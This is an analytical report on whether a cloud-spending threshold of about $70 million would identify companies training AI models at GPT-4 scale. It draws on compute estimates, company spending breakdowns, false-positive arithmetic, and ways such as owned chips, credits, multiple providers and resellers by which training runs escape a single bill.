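By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes these as over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4, but the cut-off is only about half of GPT-4's compute. Sixteen of the models have estimates of at least 2e25 FLOP, nine have lower estimates, and eight have no numerical estimate.

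Epoch rates its estimate as high-precision for only five of those sixteen models. When a developer gives too few details, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 are both estimated at close to 2e25, so an error of that size could put either one below the 1e25 cut-off. Epoch also names 22 other models for which it can't rule out training compute of 1e25 or more.

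Eight developers made the sixteen models. Three of those developers, Google, Meta and xAI, have large clusters of their own, so in mid-2025 there were perhaps a handful of known developers for a spending flag to find. The number of models will keep growing, and Epoch AI warns that any rule with a compute threshold must either cover many more models or raise the threshold over time.

### How fast training gets cheaper

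*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a nine-month doubling in efficiency, or a gain of about 2.5 times a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and needed 6.4 times less compute, which is a similar rate of 2.9 times a year. The real gain was probably larger, since V3 is more capable than GPT-4.

Comparing V3 with GPT-4o gives a very different rate. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, used 3.8e25 FLOP. If V3 matched it seven months later with 3.3e24, efficiency improved more than 60-fold per year. But Epoch inferred GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores, and over such a short interval, a moderate error in that estimate greatly changes the yearly rate. If the true figure was 2.2 times lower, which is the method's average error, the rate drops to about 17-fold per year. If it was five times lower, at the edge of Epoch's 90% range, the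 rate is only about fourfold.

Of the two comparisons, the longer is closer to the average pace of progress, while the shorter shows how quickly a follower can catch up with an existing model. A follower knows that the result is possible and can copy whatever the leader has made public. It may also train on the leader's outputs, which lowers its own compute bill but relies on compute that someone else has already paid for. The follower's pace matters more for a flag meant to find GPT-4-level models, but it is also the less certain of the two.

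More recent models suggest that the gains have continued. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. By the Commission's second formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would need more than 100 trillion tokens to reach 2e25 FLOP. Leading models train on tens of trillions, so OLMo's training almost certainly used less compute than GPT-4's. The benchmark scores don't show that OLMo equals Grok 4 in general, but they suggest that it reaches the level of GPT-4, which is much less capable than Grok 4.

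If efficiency kept improving by just 2.5 times a year after December 2024, repeating V3's final run at the same $2 an hour would cost about $900,000 at the end of 2026, and less if progress were faster. The exact rate makes little difference to a $70 million flag, which is already far too high to find models at this level. It does matter for a flag low enough to catch them, which would soon have to be set at a sum that thousands of ordinary companies could spend.

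### What frontier runs cost now

Frontier developers have used the gains to do larger training runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* finds that the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Extending that trend from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $310 million for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train.

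Epoch calculated the $490 million figure in two ways, one using chip rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and the other using hardware depreciation plus electricity. Both calculations assume 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is little evidence that this number, the most doubtful one, is right. Epoch derived it from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and from assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok-3. The true cost could be hundreds of millions of dollars higher or lower, but $70 million would be only a seventh of the estimate.

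Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given even larger figures. Meyer reported that in August 2023 Amodei suggested models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and a $10 billion model might follow by 2025. In July 2024 he said that runs costing about $1 billion were already under way, according to Stanford HAI. He named no model, and it is unclear whether that figure covered a single run or also the work around it.

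The training costs of the leading closed models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, are unknown outside the companies. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Without these figures, outsiders have to guess the chip-hours before they can estimate the cost. The $1 billion projected for the start of 2027 is extrapolated from older models, and a leading model can cost far less than the trend implies, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

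Company totals are easier to find, although they don't show what any single run cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals include inference for Anthropic's customers as well as research and training. Anthropic took about two months to spend $70 million in 2023 and about 16 hours by the summer of 2026.

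## What customers with large bills are buying

A company can pay a provider $70 million for AI chips without training a model at GPT-4 scale. It may be answering users' requests, running hundreds of small experiments, or paying for chips it reserved but doesn't use. Each such customer is a false positive, and if there are many, a provider will mostly question the wrong companies.

### Stability AI's $99 million

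The best-known example is Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In November 2022, Stability chose Amazon Web Services (AWS) as its preferred cloud, and Amazon (2022) announced that Stability was setting up one of the largest clusters of machine-learning computers on AWS. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, said the cluster was among the ten largest supercomputers in the world.

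The $99 million figure comes from a Forbes profile published in spring 2024, after Mostaque had resigned. According to Data Center Dynamics, Forbes had seen an internal forecast from October 2023 that Stability would spend $99 million on compute that year. Later accounts reported the forecast as actual spending. For example, Harrison (2024) wrote in *The Compute Bill Comes Due* that the company's cloud computing bill "was $99 million".

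Stability had underpaid its July AWS bill by $1 million and did not plan to pay the $7 million August bill when it came due at the end of October. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. Egan and Heim expected sales staff to check that a large customer could pay, but AWS let months of debt build up.

Most of the $99 million was for AWS, according to The Decoder. At August's rate, the AWS bill alone would reach $70 million in ten months. A flag based on a rolling 12-month total would therefore probably have caught Stability, if nearly all of the bill was for AI chips and Amazon counted what it had charged rather than what Stability had paid.

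Yet the models that Stability described in its papers took far less compute to train than GPT-4. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, gives 5e22 FLOP for the largest training run, a four-hundredth of GPT-4 scale. On A100s at $1.50 an hour and 35% utilisation, that run would take about 127,000 chip-hours and cost $190,000. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) says that training a small language model took about 92,000 chip-hours, which would cost $322,000 at $3.50 an hour. Even H100s running at full speed would perform only 3.3e23 FLOP in that many chip-hours, a sixtieth of GPT-4 scale.

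Both papers appeared in early 2024, so some of this training may have happened after the forecast year. Stability also made other models, but it would have needed hundreds of runs like these to match GPT-4's compute. These two runs together account for about half a million dollars.

Some of the remaining money paid for other people's work. Stability gave a sizable portion of its cloud resources to outsiders who wanted to experiment with its models, according to an article in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills*. One outside researcher estimated that a single project, since cancelled, had received at least $2.5 million worth of compute in four months, about five times the estimated cost of the two training runs combined. Experiments and inference presumably took much of the rest, but the published accounts of the forecast don't break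 the sum down by use.

Stability also planned to resell compute. Its October forecast projected $139 million in 2024 from what it called managed services, about 98% of its expected revenue. It considered passing on a cluster of A100s that it leased through CoreWeave to Andreessen Horowitz. A provider that asked only what Stability was training would have learned little about what the users of this resold compute were doing. Egan and Heim suggest asking large customers whether they sublet their chips, and to whom.

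Stability might also have exceeded a threshold set in computing operations. At $1.50 an hour, $99 million buys 66 million A100-hours, or 2.6e25 FLOP at 35% utilisation. At $3.50 an hour, it buys 1.1e25 FLOP. Stability may therefore have used as much compute as GPT-4's final training run, depending on the price, but spread over many projects.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI trained at GPT-4 scale in 2024, but its final training runs were a small part of its spending. Epoch AI based its breakdown of that spending on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch assumed it was spread over two years, which makes the full research compute cost $2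 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

To find the final runs' share, Epoch estimated the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the end of March 2025, a window that roughly allows for the delay between training and release. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges give a cost between $130 million and nearly $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch started from ranges of training FLOP. Epoch's total for all final runs was about $500 million.

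By these estimates, about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending went to final training runs, 26% to inference, and two-thirds to other R&D, including experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The estimates are rough because the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

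Flagging OpenAI would have been correct, but its bill would have passed $70 million even without a final training run. It spent that much on other R&D in about six days, and on inference in two weeks. If a smaller company split a $70 million bill the same way, only $5 million would go to final training runs. On H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, that buys about 3.5e24 FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4 scale.

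The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come close to this description. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. They estimate that final training runs accounted for about $32 million (22.6%) of MiniMax's spending and about $27 million (12.3%) of Z.ai's.

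At the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for price (about $2.10 an hour) and utilisation (about 23%), each company's final runs used roughly 1e25 FLOP in total. If that is right, neither company completed a single run at GPT-4 scale in the period, although both spent at least twice the test value. MiniMax is the less certain case because Denain and Wu's 90% range for Hailuo 02, its video model, is $5 million to $51 million, and a run at the upper end would have used about 2e25 FLOP.

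The two filings give company totals rather than a bill from each provider. MiniMax rents all of its R&D compute and Z.ai rents most of it, but either could have divided the work among several clouds and stayed below $70 million at each.

Newer figures for the largest developers separate R&D from inference but not final training runs from experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from leaked audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under R&D and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving customers. Those payments split about 64% to 36%. Both sources could be right, because the accounts show payments to only one provider and may record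 the cost of free users under another heading.

Inference appears to make up a smaller share of Anthropic's compute spending than it did a year earlier. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates from the company's October 2026 prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of the year, down from 44% a year earlier. The R&D share also includes some inference, because it covers Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the spending between R&D and serving customers.

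| Customer and period | R&D compute | Share of R&D spent on final runs | Inference | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.6 billion | Unknown | About $6 billion | Zitron |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | Unknown | At most $3 billion, including free users | Tom's Hardware |
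| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% | $38 million in nine months | Denain and Wu; inference from Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% | $9 million in six months | Denain and Wu; inference from Epoch AI |

Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give almost the same sum for twelve months. One of the periods is probably wrong, but the company is well above the test value either way.

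### Other work that fills AI chips

Most AI chips probably do work for someone other than the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The world total was equivalent to roughly 12 to 16 million H100s, so at least 6 to 8 million were left for everyone else. At $2 an hour each, $70 million rents about 4,000 H100s for a year, so the remaining chips could supply 1,500 to 2,000 customers with bills of that size. The real number must be much lower, because companies such as Google and Meta own many of these chips and small customers share many others.

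Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are one large use of AI computing. Some now use the same type of neural network as language models. Epoch cites outside estimates that recommendation systems used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Meta mostly used its own chips for this and so had no bill to flag, but it signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. A smaller social network that rented 4,000 H100s to rank posts would be a clear false positive.

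Image and video models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, usually need less training compute than the leading language models. Denain and Wu's central estimate for training Hailuo 02 is $18 million, so a developer would have to train several such models, or do a lot of inference and experimentation, to spend $70 million on compute.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is cheaper still. OpenAI built its reasoning models on top of earlier ones, and Epoch assumed that this took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the earlier models. Fine-tuning with 1% of GPT-4's training compute would cost about $280,000 on H100s at $2 an hour, so a $70 million bill would cover 250 such jobs. A firm that adapts models for many clients could conceivably spend that much, but companies rarely publish what they spend on fine-tuning.

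The same is true of scientific computing. Epoch says fields such as biology and robotics probably use some of the remaining chips, but it doesn't name a customer or give a sum. Many scientists can also use public supercomputers without receiving a commercial bill. These two uses give less reason to expect large false positives than inference or experiments do.

A customer can also have a large bill for chips it isn't using. Under its contracts, Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so its chips are unlikely to stand idle for long. But a company that signed a similar contract and then lost its customers would still have to pay. Stability planned to pass on its leased A100s to others, which suggests it could spare some of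 the chips it was paying for.

### Why the flag should count only AI chips

Cloud companies also sell storage, databases and ordinary processors, and a large business can spend more than $70 million a year on these. According to its 2019 share prospectus, the ride-hailing company Lyft had promised to spend at least $300 million on AWS over three years, and at least $80 million in each year. Lyft needed the cloud to run its app, but a rule that flagged every customer whose total cloud spending exceeded $70 million a year would have flagged it in all three years.

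AI companies' bills contain other items too. OpenAI's accounts show $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft for 2025, including $527 million for sales and marketing and $42 million for administration. The accounts don't show how much of the total was for chips, so a regulator would need the provider's itemised bill to apply the flag.

Spending on access to finished models should also be left out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, and that about 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic. A bank that buys Claude through its cloud provider could have a large AI charge on its bill without renting any chips. The provider or Anthropic would run the model, and the bank couldn't use that hardware to train another one.

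### How often a flag would be right

In this invented example, 1,000 customers rent many AI chips, and 30 of them are training models at GPT-4 scale. A spending flag catches 24 of the 30 and wrongly marks 76 of the other 970.

| | Training at GPT-4 scale | Not training at GPT-4 scale | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 894 | 900 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

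The flag identifies 80% of the target customers and wrongly flags 8% of the others. Only 24 of the 100 flags are correct, because the other customers outnumber the targets by more than 30 to one. At that ratio, even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones.

Although only 24% of flagged customers are training at GPT-4 scale, the flag may still be accurate enough to justify a phone call. A provider would need to call about four flagged customers to find each one training at that scale, compared with about 33 if it called customers at random. Cutting off all 100 flagged customers would be indefensible, since it would stop the work of 76 companies that are not training at that scale.

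The result depends heavily on the number of targets. Epoch's mid-2025 data included only eight developers with models estimated at 2e25 FLOP or more, and some of them had their own clusters, so 30 rented runs may be too many for that year. If there were 10 rented runs and the error rates stayed the same, the flag would catch 8 and wrongly mark about 78, so 9% of those it marked would be targets.

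The provider would also know about some of the correctly flagged developers already. If 20 of the 24 were companies like OpenAI, which announce their models and negotiate contracts worth billions, the provider could set them aside. Of the 80 customers left, 4 (5%) would be the unknown developers the flag is mainly meant to find.

The flag would be right much more often if almost no customers were near the threshold, as Egan and Heim expected. If it wrongly marked only 4 customers instead of 76, it would be right 24 times out of 28, or 86%. It might still miss the same six runs, because a developer could divide its work between providers. If the middle group grew instead and the flag wrongly marked 200 customers, it would be right only 11% of the time.

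### Whether inference has filled the gap

Stability was already an exception in October 2023, when Egan and Heim published their proposal, and MiniMax and Z.ai were two more by 2025. These three companies show that a customer can run up a bill above $70 million without a training run at GPT-4 scale, though they don't show how many other exceptions there are.

Both companies with a spending breakdown passed the test value mainly because of R&D, not inference. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax spent more on inference, but its R&D alone was enough to pass. Experiments are therefore a better-documented cause of false positives than inference, and they were a problem for the two-group expectation from the start.

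False positives increase when companies that train only small models, or none, start to run large inference services. Epoch thinks demand may be surging for open models, which any company can download and run on rented chips. If so, more of these companies will have compute bills above $70 million, but there is no public count of them. Inference has also grown quickly at the largest developers. Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose from $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 to $2.38 billion a year later. This growth adds no false positives, because Anthropic and OpenAI train frontier models and would be correctly flagged anyway.

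Inference also makes the flag less informative at the largest developers. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft an average of more than $16 million a day in expenses recorded as cost of revenue. If nearly all of that was for inference, OpenAI's inference spending alone would have passed $70 million in less than five days.

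## Training runs that no single bill shows

A developer can train a model at GPT-4 scale without owing any single provider $70 million, and usually without trying to hide anything. It may own its data centers, pay with credits from an investor, rent from several clouds at once, or rent through another company. In any of these cases, a test based on one large bill can miss the training run. Ownership is the easiest to measure, because a developer that trains on its own chips gets no compute bill.

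### Developers that own their chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of that compute is still billed to customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds, and Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips, but Meta has no cloud division. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division.

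Developers' in-house use is therefore well below 71% of the world total. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the five largest developers were using in December 2025, counting other chips by their speed relative to an H100. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic 1.19 million, and they rented nearly all of it. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.62 million, mostly on chips that they or their parent companies owned. The last three account for 52% of the five developers' total. The data support only a rough figure of about half, because the estimates are loose (DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million) and Meta had begun to rent some of its compute.

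A GPT-4-scale run takes about 5,850 H100s for 100 days, and SpaceXAI had roughly a hundred times that many. Smaller companies can own enough chips too. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, and Epoch AI notes that some companies buy chips to gain more control or protect their data. OpenAI and Anthropic may also own more of the chips they use in the future. Anthropic reportedly planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026.

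Lowering the threshold would not help with any of these developers, since there is no bill to compare it with. Egan and Heim left open the possibility of also requiring records from companies with large clusters of their own and from the firms that sell the hardware. They thought this would probably require a new executive order.

### How many known runs a flag could have seen

Epoch AI's list of large models doesn't show whose chips each developer used, but Epoch's research on chip ownership allows a rough count. The table covers the sixteen models up to mid-2025 with an estimated training compute of at least 2e25 FLOP.

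| Developer | Models | Whose chips | Visible to a flag on rented compute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Rented | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Rented | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth | Its own | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Its own | No |
| xAI | Grok-3 | Its own | No |
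| xAI | Grok-2 | Possibly rented from Oracle | Perhaps |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | Probably rented | Perhaps |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | Probably rented | Perhaps |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | Unknown | Perhaps |

The evidence for the "perhaps" rows is thin. Epoch AI reports that xAI used Oracle's cloud at least through 2024, the year it released Grok-2. Z.ai rents most of its research compute. For Mistral, the only clue is that Epoch used a cloud company's rental price to estimate an earlier model's compute.

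On this count, a flag could have detected 8 to 12 of the 16 runs and would have missed the rest however low its threshold was. Eight more models on Epoch's list, four from OpenAI and four from Google, have no numerical estimate. If all eight also reached GPT-4 scale, the flag could have detected 12 to 16 of 24 runs, a similar share.

The eight certain detections are less useful than they look because they all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main providers are also their investors. Microsoft did not need a spending flag to learn that OpenAI was training large models. A provider would have learned something new from a flag mainly in the four doubtful cases, where it is uncertain whether a bill even exists.

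Epoch's list also contains only models that developers have disclosed, so the count leaves out secret runs and the true miss rate could be higher. The count also depends on the assumption that each rented run produces a bill of the right size at one provider, which is often untrue.

### Compute paid for without cash

Microsoft wired OpenAI only a fraction of the $10 billion it invested. A significant part came as cloud compute, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, citing people familiar with the agreement. Such a deal gives the developer credits to spend on the investor's own cloud.

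The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, studied three partnerships of this kind. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The report found that the partnerships require developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud and include discounted compute, though not every term applies to every deal.

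A flag that counted only cash could miss training costs covered by credits. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft* cites a single anonymous TechCrunch source, who said that Microsoft's credits covered most of OpenAI's training costs, while OpenAI paid for inference largely in cash. OpenAI would have passed $70 million on inference alone, but a smaller developer might not. If a startup used $80 million of compute and paid for $60 million of it with credits, the flag would count only $20 million.

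The provider can avoid this error by counting usage before it deducts credits. It has the figures because it books the usage as revenue. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, points out that outsiders can't check them, since Microsoft doesn't break down its cloud revenue by its relationship with the customer. Lee, a doctoral researcher in sociology, wants the US securities regulator to make cloud companies publish the share of revenue that comes from firms they have invested in. That would show how common such deals are but wouldn't identify individual customers.

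Discounts are harder to correct for because they lower the recorded price. The Next Platform's *What A Tangled OpenAI Web We CoreWeave* supposes, based on OpenAI's behavior rather than a documented rate, that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about half the usual Azure price. If a customer got H100s for $1 an hour instead of $2, a GPT-4-scale run would cost it $14 million, and it could complete five by the time its bill reached $70 million. A provider could value every customer's chip-hours at the same standard price, but it would then be measuring compute, with dollars only as the unit.

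A provider can also lower the real price without changing the invoice by giving the customer shares. When OpenAI signed a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in 2025, CoreWeave agreed to give OpenAI $350 million of stock. That amounts to a rebate of about 3%, too little to affect whether a bill is flagged, but nothing stops a provider from giving more.

### Several providers at once

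OpenAI once got nearly all its compute from Microsoft. In the October 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity. The analyst Zeus Kerravala told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had already been struggling to honor that arrangement. Microsoft also lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute, according to Deep Quarry, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI also had contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle, Google and Amazon.

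A single provider's bill can still reveal OpenAI, even though it spreads its work this widely. Its CoreWeave contract alone averages about $2.4 billion a year, which passes $70 million in eleven days. The same is true of Anthropic, which agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. At that rate, the bill passes $70 million in less than two days.

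Developers whose total spending is only a few times the threshold can go unflagged if they split it between cloud providers. For example, the developer in the earlier calculation spends $112 million on H100s, including $28 million for a final run at GPT-4 scale. If it rents equally from two clouds, each bill is $56 million and neither provider flags it.

Bills can be just as misleading when a developer divides its work by type. A developer might run its experiments on one cloud and its final training run on another that has a large, well-connected cluster. The first provider would bill $84 million and flag the customer, while the second would bill $28 million and not notice. If the first provider asked, the developer could truthfully say it was running experiments there, and the provider would correctly conclude that no GPT-4-scale run had happened on its chips.

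Developers have good commercial reasons to divide their work like this. A single cloud may not have enough chips, and different clouds offer different types. Anthropic, for example, rents chips designed by Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia's. Using several providers is therefore poor evidence that a customer is trying to avoid being flagged.

### Resellers and parent companies

Microsoft accounted for about $1.19 billion, or 62%, of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion in sales in 2024. The Next Platform wonders whether all the capacity Microsoft rented went to OpenAI's training. Neither company has confirmed this, but Epoch AI reports that Microsoft rents chips from smaller AI clouds and then rents them out to its own customers.

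In an arrangement like this, CoreWeave would flag Microsoft but learn very little from doing so. The run would still appear on Microsoft's bill to the final user, but relying on that bill works only if every company in the chain has to apply the flag. If the last reseller is exempt or based in another country, the company training the model may not appear on any bill that a regulator can obtain.

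The companies in the chain also change. xAI built its Memphis data centers for its own models, but after SpaceX acquired xAI, the combined company began renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. A rule that listed compute providers by name in 2025 would probably have left out xAI and SpaceX. Google is a cloud company, so SpaceX can't assume that Google is the final user of the capacity it rents.

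A provider may also not know which part of a parent company is using its chips. Meta, for example, could use rented chips to rank posts or to train its most advanced models. Several subsidiaries could also each rent chips under their own names, with no bill large enough to stand out.

Egan and Heim's questions about subletting and ownership address part of this problem. The provider would have to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a customer company or has substantial control over it. It would also have to spot a single customer behind several accounts, which they think cloud companies already do to enforce their terms of service. But a spending flag starts these checks only after a bill passes the threshold, so a subsidiary with a $30 million bill would never have to name its parent. To avoid this, the provider would have to ask about ownership well before a customer's bill reached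 $70 million.

### Bills come after the work

Even a run that appears in full on one bill may appear too late. Stability's AWS bill for August 2023 wasn't due until the end of October. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which rents 14,600 H100s for 100 days, gets an invoice every 30 days. The third invoice brings the total to $63 million on day 90. The fourth brings it to $70 million on day 120, which is 20 days after the run ended and 80 days after the run passed GPT-4 scale.

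A contract gives much earlier notice. The developer in this example would have agreed to pay $70 million before it used any chips. Egan and Heim's reply to the timing problem relies on such agreements. The provider may also need time to install the hardware. In May 2025, CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered chips into use, but by late that year it needed only weeks.

The reply is convincing for a new customer that orders thousands of chips at once for a fixed period, but much weaker for a customer that already has them. OpenAI's CoreWeave contract would pay for about 85 GPT-4-scale runs a year at $2 per H100-hour, or about 28 at roughly $6, the list price implied by The Next Platform's figures. The contract shows that OpenAI could do such a run at any time over five years, but not whether or when it does. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s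 could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time.

A company that rents chips for inference can also move some of them to training without signing a new contract, and its bill would stay the same. A customer that grows through many modest orders may never have the kind of negotiation that Egan and Heim describe, although their chip-hour warnings would still flag it if it stayed with one provider.

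They were also writing during a severe chip shortage. By November 2026, data centers in Asia had spare chips, so some customers could probably get a cluster at shorter notice. But if Musk is right that large, well-connected clusters were still getting more expensive, the biggest orders still needed planning. A provider should therefore apply the flag to signed contracts as well as past spending, and use its daily usage records instead of waiting for invoices.

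### Deliberate splitting and shared records

Some customers may divide their purchases to stay below a published threshold. The history of the $10,000 reporting rule for US banks suggests that customers are more likely to do this when the authorities enforce a rule. Regulators did not enforce the bank rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers. Congress later made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

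That law depends on the customer's purpose, because people also have innocent reasons to make several small payments. Honest developers likewise commonly use several clouds, so a rule against splitting compute would have to cover only splitting meant to avoid the flag, and a regulator would have to prove that intent.

Split purchases are also hard to find because a provider can add up one customer's accounts on its own cloud but can't see what the customer spends elsewhere. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that detection is probably feasible if providers share their records.

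US antitrust law may stop cloud companies from sharing records of their customers' compute use. The companies compete for the same customers, and if they told each other who was buying how much, they could use the information to divide up the market or keep prices high. Egan and Heim want the Justice Department and the FTC to publish guidance on what providers may share, and suggest that Congress could protect a well-designed scheme by law. They find some encouragement in an earlier statement by the two agencies that companies could properly share information about cybersecurity threats. The comparison is loose, because compute records would reveal details about a competitor's customers, while cyberattack reports describe a threat the companies share.

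Privacy is the other obstacle. Cloud contracts contain confidentiality clauses, and the size of a developer's order can reveal its plans. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models. FTC staff were already concerned that these companies could use sensitive information about their AI partners to develop competing products, and shared records would also give them information about other developers.

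Egan and Heim point to cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would protect small customers better than the developers in question, whose names would match. Providers could instead report to a government office that added up the bills and kept them from competitors. That office would need legal authority to collect the records, which would be weakest over providers abroad. A developer that rented part of its compute in another country could still show US authorities only part of its bill.

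## Telling training from other work with technical data

Once a bill triggers the flag, the provider can check its own technical records before it asks the customer anything. These records may show whether the customer trained one large model, trained many small ones, or only ran existing models, but they won't show how capable a model is. The provider can check them without reading the customer's code or data, which cloud companies generally promise not to do without permission.

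### From the invoice to the chip

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's technical information into layers. They drew on published privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers already collect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, to charge customers |
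| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running |
| Chip data | How busy each chip is, traffic to and from its memory | Some do |
| Code and data | Model design, training data | No |

A customer can hardly falsify billing records, but those records only show what the chips could have done. Power and network data are more informative. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips evenly busy, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot's load rises and falls with use, and every question and answer crosses the internet. These signs aren't conclusive, because a company that generates synthetic data around the clock might also keep its chips evenly busy and send little over the internet. The signs also change as developers adopt new algorithms and hardware.

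Chip data can also remove one of the largest uncertainties in the earlier cost calculations, which is whether the customer used 16-bit numbers or the faster 8-bit ones. Some chips can count operations by number format, so a provider could see which the customer was using. This is difficult when the customer rents "bare metal" machines, on which it controls all the software, but the provider still has the power and network data.

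### What an upper limit can rule out

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer has used in total, without necessarily knowing what it was used for. This total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run.

Billing records alone can't rule out GPT-4-scale training, about 2e25 FLOP, by any H100 customer flagged for spending at least $70 million. A customer that rents 4,000 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour owes $70 million. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform 1.2e26 FLOP, six times GPT-4 scale. At that price, the maximum falls below 2e25 FLOP only for customers that spent less than about $11 million, who wouldn't have been flagged. Even at $12.29 per chip-hour, the highest H100 price on IntuitionLabs' list, $70 million buys enough chip-hours for slightly more than 2e25 FLOP.

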